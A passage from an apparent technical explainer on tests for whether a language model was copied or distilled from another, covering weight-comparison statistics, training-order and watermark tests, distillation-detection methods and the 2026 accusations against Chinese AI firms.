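| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | −10.34 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |

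Comparing weights completely separates the models built from Llama 2 from those with separate starting weights. This holds even for Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Comparing outputs doesn't separate the two groups, because the model that behaves most like Llama 2 is the first Llama, which has separate starting weights.

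The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. The test gave a p-value of 0.57 for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which come from the same developer, so a shared developer doesn't imply shared weights.

Two models with the same training but different starting weights are a good control for similar behaviour. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran three tests with exact p-values at four points in training, and the 12 p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.93. Neither model was a student of the other, but the result supports the expectation that a student trained from fresh weights would test as unrelated to its teacher, even if it mimicked the teacher closely.

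### Disguised and restructured copies

The exact tests fail if someone reorders a copied model's hidden units, and they don't apply to models with different designs. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised another test, based on the MLPs in Llama and many other models. Each hidden unit in these MLPs multiplies two numbers, one from a "gate" matrix and one from an "up" matrix. Anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both matrices in the same way, or the model's outputs will change.

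The researchers run both models on the same text, pair their hidden units once by gate activations and once by up activations, and measure how well the two pairings agree. In a disguised copy, both pairings recover the same reordering, while for unrelated models the pairings should have nothing in common. There is no proof that the result is a valid p-value, but over the 141 pairs of unrelated models it was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a p-value should be.

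This version can also compare individual layers of models of different sizes. It showed which of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B probably became the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by pruning the larger model. The smaller model's MLPs have 8,192 hidden units instead of 14,336, and in the first layer, the units that were kept came from all parts of the original MLP.

The extra flexibility could produce a false positive when the suspect is a distilled student. If a student learned the same hidden units as its teacher, in any order, the two pairings would agree and the models would test as related. Zhu and colleagues' robustness check shows that this can happen in a single layer. They replaced one of the MLPs in Vicuna, a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2, with a new MLP that was twice as wide and had random weights. They then trained the new MLP to reproduce the old one's outputs, and repeated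 this for each of the 32 layers. Every retrained layer tested as related to the corresponding layer of Llama 2.

That helps detect stolen models, but each new MLP was in effect a small distilled student with fresh weights, and close imitation was enough to make it test as related. A student of a whole model, however, learns only from the teacher's final outputs, which constrain its inner layers much less.

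The two OLMo models leave some doubt about how much separate models converge. Their values on this test fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and then 0.027 as training went on. Four numbers can easily fall in order by chance, but they would also fall if the models were gradually developing similar units. The 141 unrelated Llama pairs are evidence against such convergence, since most of those models were trained for much longer and showed no such effect.

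In the first MLP, the test gave a value of about 10⁻⁶³ for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, compared with 0.77 for DistilGPT-2 and OpenAI's original GPT. The low value fits the evidence that Hugging Face started DistilGPT-2 from some of GPT-2's layers, but it doesn't prove this, because a layer that had learned to imitate GPT-2's closely might also get a low value.

### The centred residual signature

Thakur and Khoury compare weights in a form that doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units. An MLP reads the residual stream through one matrix, W_in, and writes to it through another, W_out. If one ignores the nonlinear step between them, the MLP's effect is the branch product

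M = W_out W_in

Reordering the hidden units replaces W_in with P W_in and W_out with W_out Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. The product M = W_out W_in stays the same because PᵀP is the identity matrix. In a ReLU network, a unit's incoming weights can also be multiplied by a positive constant and its outgoing weights divided by the same constant, which again leaves M unchanged.

Branch products can't be compared directly to test for shared ancestry, because training gives even those of unrelated networks a common pattern. The diagonal entries of M have a sum that is unusually large in magnitude and negative in most blocks. Roughly, a block with a negative sum subtracts a little of its input. The pattern appears only in networks with a residual stream. Thakur and Khoury suggest that it builds up because W_in and W_out receive linked updates during training, an explanation they call plausible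 but unproven.

To remove the common part, they subtract the average of the diagonal:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the width of the residual stream and I is the identity matrix. An invented example with a width of 2 shows the effect. A slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

| | Model A | Model B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch product M | −4, 1 / 0, −2 | −2, 2 / 2, −4 | 0.74 |
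| Average of the diagonal | −3 | −3 | |
| Remainder R | −1, 1 / 0, 1 | 1, 2 / 2, −1 | 0 |

The two models looked similar only because both had large negative numbers on the diagonal. In Thakur and Khoury's small language models, removing this shared diagonal pattern reduced the average similarity of unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. To compute the lineage score, an algorithm first matches each block of one model with a block of the other. The score is the cosine similarity of what remains in the matched blocks after the pattern is removed, averaged over all blocks.

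#### Descendants, independent models and students

Thakur and Khoury built two main benchmarks, one with 52 pairs of small networks trained on artificial numerical tasks and the other with 45 pairs of the small story-writing models. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 1 on both benchmarks. In a similar test, a score based only on the diagonal pattern had an AUC of 0.417, worse than guessing.

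Among the story-writing models, every descendant scored at least 0.855, and no other model scored above 0.004. The lowest-scoring descendant was a copy with 70% of its weights removed. The margin was narrower in another set of 159 pairs of small networks, where copies with 85% of their weights removed scored as low as 0.58 and unrelated networks scored as high as 0.20.

Plain cosine similarity between the weights also perfectly separated related from unrelated models on both main benchmarks. The lineage score does better only when someone has disguised a copy. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the hidden units of fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the plain cosine similarity to the original fell by over 93%, while the lineage score didn't change.

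There is little evidence about distilled students. The numerical benchmark includes six and the story-writing benchmark three, and all nine scored like independent models. The set of 159 pairs adds nine more students. The three story-writing students agreed with their teachers hardly more often than unrelated models did, so their results don't show what happens when a student imitates its teacher almost perfectly.

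Such a student would probably still score near 0, because the dimensions of the residual stream have no natural order either. A student with fresh weights would arrange them in its own way, so the entries of its branch products wouldn't line up with the teacher's even if both models had learned the same steps.

A thief could exploit the same fact. Thakur and Khoury note that rotating the residual stream would destroy the score, but they argue that in current models a rotation would also change the outputs, because each dimension has its own learned scale. A thief could instead reorder the dimensions and their scales together, which would leave the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues use such reorderings in one of their exact tests. Thakur and Khoury's disguises reorder only the hidden units, so their results don't show that the score can withstand a reordering of the residual dimensions.

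The score also requires both models to have the same number of blocks and the same width. Developers usually make students smaller than their teachers, so the score can't be computed for many real pairs. For example, Thakur and Khoury couldn't use it on GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 because the two models have different numbers of blocks.

#### How many controls a p-value needs

Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score is higher than every control's. If the suspect model is unrelated, it and the n controls are all equally likely to score highest, so the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1).

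Llama 2 had seven such controls, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. The chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995, about 2,500 times as high as the highest control, but its p-value is still 0.125 because the calculation uses only the ranking. Getting to 0.01 would take 99 controls, and few designs have that many separately trained models. Testing more pairs from the same few models doesn't help. The 84 unrelated pairs in the set of 159 involve only three reference models, and Thakur and Khoury put the effective sample size at three.

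Zhu and colleagues' exact test avoids this limit because researchers can generate as many controls as they want by reordering one model's units. The gap between 0.995 and 0.0004 is still persuasive because unrelated weights would be unlikely to be so similar, not because of the formal p-value.

The lineage score is the same whichever model comes first, so it doesn't show which model descends from the other. A high score can mean that A came from B, that B came from A, or that both came from a third model. Zhu and colleagues' tests don't distinguish these cases either. An investigator needs release dates, training records or other documents to tell them apart.

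### Tests without access to the suspect's weights

Companies that sell access to a model often keep its weights private, so an investigator has only its outputs. A test based on outputs alone can't show that a perfect mimic started from fresh weights, because the mimic's outputs are the same as its teacher's. Such a test may still distinguish real students from copies, because real students imitate their teachers imperfectly.

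#### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on a pattern in how language models memorize training data. They memorize recent examples better than earlier ones, though traces of the earlier ones remain. The title compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which someone has written over an older, erased text.

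The developer of the original model takes passages from its training data and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. If the suspect derives from the original, passages from late in training should tend to have higher probabilities. Developers usually shuffle their data, in which case the probabilities from a model with no link to that training run are independent of the training order, and the test's p-value is exact.

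The correlation is only about 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.0008 with 100,000 passages and about 10⁻²³ with a million. Some passages are easy for every model to predict, and subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities to correct for this reduces the number of passages needed by about a factor of ten.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three models with the weakest results, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. A Pythia model trained on nearly the same data in a different order showed almost no correlation, so similar training data alone doesn't produce a positive result. The method also exposed a probable labelling error in a public Pythia model, which was supposedly trained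 on a version of the data without duplicates but matched the order of the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

Unlike the null hypothesis for the weights, this one is that the model is independent of the teacher's training run. A distilled student isn't independent of it, because it learned from outputs that the run shaped, so a student with fresh weights could correctly test positive. The effect would probably be strongest if the student trained on soft labels for the teacher's own training passages, where it could directly copy the teacher's slightly higher probabilities.

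The teacher's text carries some of the trace too. In another version of the test, Kuditipudi and colleagues examined only text from a suspect model. They retrained small models on the last 2% of the data in new orders, then checked whether the text was more probable under the original than under these variants. About 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. A student trained on enough of the teacher's text could in principle pick up the same trace. But the derivatives in their main experiments all inherited weights, so it is unknown how much of it a student with newly initialized weights would pick up.

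#### Unusual wrong answers

For that test, the developer also needs the original model's training order. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. Each question's options divide the possible answers into a few categories, which the researchers call decision regions, so they can compare two models' choices without comparing the models' wording.

They start with 3,000 questions from a general knowledge test and keep those on which the original model:

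- gives a wrong answer
- usually gives the same wrong answer when the options change places
- prefers that answer by a clear margin
- gives an answer that an unrelated model seldom chooses

They rank the remaining questions by the last two criteria and use the best 40. The suspect answers each question with its options in four different orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original's. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-tuned descendant matched the original 32 times, and an unrelated Qwen model matched it 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

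Zhang and colleagues tested their method, Stemma, on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models; 98 of the pairs were related. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967, and at a threshold where 1% of unrelated pairs tested positive, it caught 87.8% of the related ones. At that error rate, if only one suspect in 100 were a copy, fewer than half of the models that tested positive would be copies. Much of Stemma's advantage over older methods came from its tolerance of different prompt formats. When every model received plain prompts, a simpler method that compares next tokens had a higher AUC (0.988 against 0.965), although Stemma still caught more copies at the 1% threshold.

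A student that had copied its teacher's unusual mistakes would score as high as a fine-tuned copy, whatever its starting weights. A student trained only on the teacher's mathematics solutions, for example, might never learn those mistakes and could score as low as an unrelated model. The benchmark doesn't show how often either happens. It includes six models labelled as distilled, but each began as an existing model and was then trained on text from a teacher. Zhang and colleagues count each as a relative of the model that supplied its weights, so a high score for these pairs is evidence of inherited weights, not of training on the teacher's outputs.

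## Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs

Comparing weights can show which model a student's weights came from, but not which model wrote its training text. To find the teacher, an investigator has to look for traces of the teacher's text in the student's behaviour. The simplest way is to collect text from several candidate teachers and pick the one whose text has the highest probability under the student.

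Rawat and colleagues found that comparing the raw probabilities a student assigns to each candidate's text usually picks the wrong teacher. They fine-tuned each small model on about 1,000 answers from one of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the 19 students whose mathematics scores improved. The candidates were these three teachers and Gemma-3-27B, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Raw probabilities identified the true teacher for 28.6% of the Llama students and none of the Qwen or GPT-OSS students. When the researchers instead measured how much training changed the probability of each candidate's text, they identified the true teacher in all 19 cases.

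Raw probabilities are misleading because some text is easy for any language model to predict. A student can assign high probability to a candidate teacher's formulaic solutions even if it never trained on them. Comparing the student's answers with each candidate's was no more reliable. Comparing the answers by their embeddings identified the right teacher for all seven Llama students, but for only one of six Qwen students and none of the six GPT-OSS students.

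### Measuring the change from an earlier version

The better method needs a reference model, which is an earlier or related version of the suspected student. Each candidate answers the same questions, and each answer gets a score:

score = reference's loss − student's loss

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a positive score means the student predicts the answer better than the reference does. Here are invented averages for three candidates over 200 questions.

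| Candidate | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Candidate B is the most likely teacher because its text became much more predictable to the student after the training. Candidate A's text has the lowest loss under the student, so choosing by raw probability would give A, but that text was almost as predictable before the training.

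Some candidate always scores highest, even if the real teacher isn't on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin between the top two scores, which is 0.18 here. The real teacher should score clearly higher than the rest, while candidates unrelated to the student should score about the same as each other.

To decide how large the margin must be, the researchers use students whose teachers they know. They test each student once with its teacher on the list and once without, then choose the threshold that best separates the two cases. For their own students, the most accurate threshold was 0.067.

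A significance test then checks whether the margin could exceed the threshold by luck. It uses the difference between B's and C's scores on each question. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, and

t = (0.18 − 0.067) / 0.035 ≈ 3.2

This gives a p-value of about 0.0008. Because B was the best of three candidates, the researchers would multiply the p-value by two, the number of other candidates, to get 0.0016. They use a rank-based test if the differences don't follow a normal distribution. They then repeat the whole procedure with a second set of questions, and conclude that distillation took place only if both p-values are below 0.05 and both sets point to the same teacher.

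The test compares the margin with 0.067 and not with zero because, with 200 questions, even a trivial margin can differ significantly from zero.

### How well the method works on new cases

The test questions don't have to resemble the student's training data. Rawat and colleagues used programming questions to identify the teachers of students trained on mathematics. The true teacher also ranked first after one student had trained on only 32 examples, whichever of the three teachers it was.

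Deciding whether a list of candidates includes the teacher is harder than picking the teacher from a list known to include it. The researchers were right in 82.9% of cases when they set the decision threshold using other students of the same teachers, but in 60.5% when they used students of other teachers, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Some teachers leave a stronger signal in their students than others. The full test detected all 12 students of GPT-OSS and Qwen3-8B, which write out long reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama, which does not. A threshold suited to the strong signals misses the Llama students, but including those students when setting the threshold lowers it and produces false detections. When the researchers set the threshold without the tested teacher and also removed that teacher from the list of candidates, the test attributed 5 of the 19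 students to a wrong candidate. The researchers call this explanation suggestive because they had only three teachers.

They also tested seven public models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1: six from DeepSeek and s1.1-32B. R1 ranked first among ten candidates for all seven. The full test detected R1 in six and identified no other candidate as the teacher when R1 was left off the list. As before, they set the threshold using other students of the same teacher. The threshold of 0.067 from the controlled experiments gave the correct result in only 53.6% of these cases.

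The negative cases in these accuracy tests are all students whose real teacher is missing from the list of candidates. The figures therefore don't measure how often the method would wrongly identify a teacher for a model that wasn't distilled from any.

The method also depends on several conditions:

- **A suitable reference.** In the controlled experiments it was the exact model from which the student started, so the teacher's text accounted for the whole difference. A related model can also work, but with references that lacked instruction tuning, the method never identified GPT-OSS as the teacher of an instruction-tuned Llama student. A reference that had already learned from the teacher would hide part of the signal.
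- **Visible reasoning.** When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they identified R1 as the teacher of none of its students. Many commercial models show only answers or summaries.
- **Ordinary prompts.** When Llama wrote the training text in an unusual format unknown to the tester, accuracy fell to 50%. Showing the candidates a few of the student's own answers raised it to 75%.
- **One teacher at the last stage.** The experiments don't cover students that learned from several models or at several stages.

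### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three models whose training is not public. The strongest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The researchers used QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version from November 2024, as the reference. R1 ranked first on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. R1 came out in January 2025 and the final QwQ-32B in March, so the timing would have allowed Alibaba to train QwQ-32B on R1's text. The researchers say only that this is possible.

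QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1 were among the highest-scoring models for R1 itself. The reference, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, was smaller and older than R1, so the two models differ in far more than one round of training.

Rawat and colleagues supported R1's link to o1 with a test based on non-ASCII characters, such as typographic bullets, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 models often use. For each model tested, they scored o1's answers twice, once with these characters intact and once with each replaced by a plain-text code, and measured how much the codes worsened the score. The gap was 0.937 for R1, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's answers and at most 0.037 for models that probably had not learned from o1.

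R1's gap is over 12 times as large as that of any known student of o1. This could be because DeepSeek used far more of o1's text than the 1,000 examples in the experiment, but the choice of reference model may also explain much of the gap. For GPT-OSS-120B, changing only the reference from its smaller sibling to OpenAI's much older GPT-2 XL raised the gap from 0.32 to 0.83.

GPT-OSS had no good reference model. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, the top candidates were R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, which may have learned from o1. OpenAI made both o1 and GPT-OSS, so it could have used o1's text without taking anything from a competitor. o1's low rank doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI hides o1's original reasoning. Rawat and colleagues call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain and describe all three cases as a preliminary exploration. One author works at OpenAI, which also helped fund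 the study, and this may matter when weighing the result on DeepSeek.

### Other designs and their controls

An earlier version of the student is one possible baseline. Other researchers use different baselines, which require different kinds of access and leave different explanations open.

| Test | What the investigator needs | Baseline | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from a reference | Student's and reference's probabilities, candidates' text | Earlier version of the student | Anything else that changed between the versions |
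| Shadow models | Teacher's text, questions used in the student's training, money to train many models | Models trained without the teacher | Training on a different teacher |
| Teacher's confidence | Student's text, teacher's probabilities | Text from independent models | The student already wrote like the teacher |
| Expert routing | Text from teacher and student, a helper model to train | A model trained without the teacher | Training on a different teacher |
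| Synthesised inputs | Student's weights, teacher's outputs | Other candidate teachers | The real teacher isn't on the list |
| Watermark | Teacher's secret key, student's text | Random keys that the teacher never used | The marked text arrived indirectly |

#### Shadow models

In *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) created their own comparison groups by fine-tuning 100 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, each on a random half of 500 questions. Fifty of these shadow models learned from the written reasoning of the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other fifty from the reference answers supplied with the questions.

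For each question, Chen and Du measure how probable the teacher's reasoning is under every shadow model and fit a bell curve to each group. They then take the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods of the suspect's value under the two curves. A single question separated the two groups only weakly, with an AUC of 0.67, but the sum over all 500 separated them perfectly. If the questions were independent, an average difference of half a standard deviation on each would become about 11 standard deviations over 500.

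The p-value comes from ranking the suspect's total among those of the 50 shadow models that weren't trained on the teacher's text, so it can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. Chen and Du also note that the method takes a lot of compute for large models, that the investigator must know some of the questions in the suspect's training data, and that the suspect must have been trained the same way as the shadow models.

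Their design also lacks a group trained on a different model's reasoning. A suspect trained on Mistral's reasoning, for example, might resemble Qwen's students more than it resembles models trained on reference answers. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect training on Qwen's reasoning, but not that it can distinguish Qwen from other possible teachers.

#### The teacher's confidence

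*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) introduces DistillTrace, a method designed for models that handle images as well as text. It runs the comparison in the other direction, measuring the probability that the teacher gives to text written by the suspect model. Each token's score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the teacher gives that token. The score is 2.2 for a probability of 0.9 and 0 for a probability of 0.5.

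A high average score from the teacher could just mean that the question has an obvious answer. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues have four independent models answer the same question and subtract the teacher's average score for their answers from the suspect's score. They then use a rank test over 200 questions to check whether the suspect consistently scores higher.

DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85 on 64 distilled models and caught 33% of them at a threshold with 1% false positives. Seven older fingerprinting methods, including some that compare weights, had AUCs of about 0.5 on the same models. When the suspect model generated text with different sampling settings, DistillTrace's AUC fell to 0.71 and the share of distilled models it caught fell to 10%.

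Using independent models as a baseline corrects for easy questions but not for how the suspect model wrote before distillation. One student was a small Qwen model and one teacher was a larger Qwen model, so that student's wording may have resembled that teacher's even before distillation. Scoring the student's starting model as well would separate this earlier resemblance from the effect of distillation.

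#### Synthesised inputs

An investigator who has the student's weights can also use them to choose better test inputs. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce images that the student, an image classifier, labels confidently and that cause typical activity inside it. They then gave these images to the student and each candidate teacher, and picked the candidate whose output probabilities were most similar to the student's.

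On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with four candidate teachers, the test identified the correct one 82% of the time using five synthetic images and 58% of the time using five real training images. With 100 images, real images did better, at 95% against 87%. On ImageNet, a larger collection, 100 synthetic images gave 75% accuracy with three candidates. For models that generate pictures from text, Shi and colleagues used an empty prompt and identified the teachers of all ten students with 50 pictures.

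The method works only if the teacher had a strong influence on the student. The students learned partly from the teacher's probabilities and partly from the correct labels. When the teacher's share of the loss was below about half, a student could be as close to an independent model with the same architecture as the student as it was to its teacher. Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work.

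### Expert routing: a shared process or a trace of training?

In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that distillation passes on a teacher's internal "structural habits" as well as its answers. They look for these habits in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router at each layer sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts.

Li and colleagues record which experts a model uses for each subject and which ones it uses together. The numbering of experts is arbitrary, so they match the experts of two models to make the patterns as similar as possible, then measure the remaining distance. For each of nine datasets, they trained one student with text from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and one without it. They then checked whether the method could identify the distilled student in each pair.

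The reported accuracies are 94% and 100%. The 94% is an average over four subject areas and corresponds to eight of the nine pairs. Guessing would get at least eight right about 2% of the time, so the signal is probably real. But the test took as given that exactly one model in each pair was a student of R1, and no model in the experiment had learned from a different teacher.

The evidence for a shared process is much weaker, because Li and colleagues had no access to R1's routing. They trained another mixture-of-experts model, Moonlight, on R1's answers to 280 prompts and used Moonlight's routing in place of R1's. Their results therefore show how Moonlight routes tokens after learning to write like R1. R1 has 256 experts to choose from at each layer and Moonlight has 64, and nobody checked whether the two models' routing patterns are similar.

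The 100% result points even more clearly to the text. In that version, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Moonlight on each student's answers too and compared only the copies. Accuracy rose even though the test no longer used the students' own routing. Two copies of the same model will tend to use their experts in similar ways if they learn from similar text, whatever happened inside the models that wrote it. An existing method that uses only writing style picked the right student in seven of the nine pairs, one fewer than the test that used the students' actual routing.

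The signatures are therefore evidence that a model was trained on R1's text, not that it shares a computation with R1. Researchers could test for a shared computation using a teacher whose routing they can read. They would switch off matched experts in the teacher, its students and control models, then check whether the same abilities decline.

### Watermarks in the teacher's text

The tests so far rely on habits the teacher already has, which other models may share. A provider can instead add a pattern that no other model has. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. To watermark its text, the provider computes these numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens. Suppose the numbers for one key favour "we" over "the" after "therefore". The teacher then favours "we" whenever it has just written "therefore", and a student trained on enough of its text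 picks up a slight preference for "we" there too. Averaged over all possible keys, the teacher's probabilities stay the same, so readers don't notice the watermark.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that such traces survive in a student. With open access to the student, they got a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked. Without that access, their test checks whether the student produces the tokens that the key favours unusually often. This works poorly when the numbers depend on the last three tokens rather than only the last one, because any particular three-token sequence seldom recurs.

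Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, avoid counting tokens. They take a small helper model and compute its gradient for a text, meaning the change in its weights that would make the text more probable. The procedure has four steps:

1. Average the gradients for the suspect's answers.
2. Do the same for teacher text written with the real key, and for teacher text written with each of many decoy keys that the provider never used in public.
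3. Remove the 100 directions in which the gradients of ordinary, unwatermarked models vary most.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between what remains for the suspect and for each key, and see where the real key ranks.

If the real key ranks first among 999 decoys, the p-value is 1/1,000.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students that had learned mathematical reasoning from a watermarked teacher. At a 0.1% false positive rate, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The signal survived pruning, storing the weights at lower precision, and reinforcement learning. Further training on unwatermarked text weakened it in the student's outputs, but it remained in the weights.

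The decoy keys largely solve the problem of finding an independent control. A model that never learned from the marked text, directly or indirectly, can favour the real key over the decoys only by chance, even if its style and training data closely resemble the teacher's. The p-value is exact for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' test with reordered hidden units.

The main drawback of watermarking is that the provider must mark the text before anyone copies it. Chang and colleagues write that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. That watermark can't help settle a dispute about a student model trained before then. Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can often weaken or remove a watermark.

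### What a positive result is worth

The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on what share of the tested models were distilled from that teacher. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models were, and that a test flags 90% of these students but also 20% of the other models. It will flag 90 students and 180 other models. Only 90 of the 270 flagged models are students, so a positive result means a 33% chance of distillation. A negative result is more informative, since only 10 of the 730 models the test doesn't flag are students.

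The same calculation for the published tests shows how much the false positive rate matters. Each row assumes that 10% of the models are students of the teacher.

| Test | Students detected | False positives | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| Rawat and colleagues, unfamiliar teacher | 68% | 26% | 22% |
| Huang and colleagues | 33% | 1% | 78% |
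| Chang and colleagues, three-token watermark | 45% | 0.1% | 98% |

The watermark test misses over half of the students, but its positive results are the most reliable. These figures are valid only if error rates from the experiments hold for new models, which is doubtful for the tests without decoy keys. The false positives in the second row, for instance, come from 19 students of other teachers.

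Other evidence can change the starting probability. If leaked messages or account records already put the chance of distillation at 50%, a positive result from the 90% test raises it to 82%. A second test adds less information if it responds to the same feature as the first. For example, a model with a style like the teacher's could produce false positives on both a test based on probabilities and one based on expert routing.

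### Indirect exposure

The teacher's text, or habits derived from it, can reach a student in several ways, so even a correct positive result may not mean that the developer queried the teacher.

Two models that learned from the same third model can look like teacher and student. An investigator who includes the common teacher among the candidates may still identify it, but if it is private or has been withdrawn, one of its other students may rank first. The high scores of R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview for GPT-OSS could have a similar cause, with o1 as the common source. If B learned from A and C learned from B, C may also carry traces of A even if its developer never used A.

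If a developer has one model solve problems and another paraphrase the solutions, Rawat and colleagues say they don't know which of the two their method would identify. In Chen and Du's experiments with shadow models, students trained on paraphrased solutions scored lower than ordinary students, especially when Mistral did the paraphrasing. The test still flagged all of them at a threshold of 0.05.

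Accidental training on model-written web text is the hardest explanation to rule out. Suppose a developer released a reference model in 2023 and its successor in 2026, each trained on web pages from its time. Between those years, users will have posted many answers from popular models. The successor will then predict those models' text better than the reference does, and the score will rise as if the developer had distilled them. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, 32 examples were enough to reveal a teacher, but the student had trained on nothing else since the reference. It is unclear how much stray text would produce the same effect when mixed into trillions of other tokens.

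A watermark doesn't remove this ambiguity, since text keeps its mark when a user posts it online. A provider that gave each customer a separate key could narrow down where the text came from. An investigator could also use query logs. If a suspected account asked the teacher 10,000 questions, the investigator could compare the student's score on those questions with its score on similar questions the account never asked. Web text and a shared teacher should raise both scores about equally, whereas direct use of the account's answers should raise the score on the logged questions more.

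## The evidence in the disputes over Kimi K3 and Composer 2

Public accusations of distillation in 2026 have relied more on account records than on tests of the accused models. In February, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs to improve their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. The metadata from some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

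This kind of evidence avoids a problem with comparing models, which is that unrelated models often sound alike. But it shows only that a company collected Claude's outputs, not how much they influenced a finished model. The evidence about MiniMax shows slightly more. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax wanted outputs from the newest model for its own training, but doesn't show what its model learned from them.

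### What the counts measure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active throughout the three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
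| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals are a poor measure of how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The totals can also miss training data. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude for distillation, but the report gives no total for SenseTime.

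Claude also did work other than writing text for a student to imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Xiaomi had it grade answers, and that Alibaba used it to help build software for training models. A student rewarded for answers Claude rates highly may learn Claude's preferences, but it writes those answers itself. A test for Claude's phrasing would probably find little trace of the grading, and help with software leaves even less to detect.

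Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but only that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes the underlying logs or a comparison between Claude and the accused companies' models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so independent confirmation would strengthen its case.

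In September, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, made similar accusations in a joint advisory about Chinese distillation campaigns. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory names six companies, including five of the seven that Anthropic named. The agencies date Moonshot's activity to at least mid-2025 and say the company used American models to improve Kimi's programming and mathematics. The advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on them.

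### Was Kimi K3 distilled from Fable?

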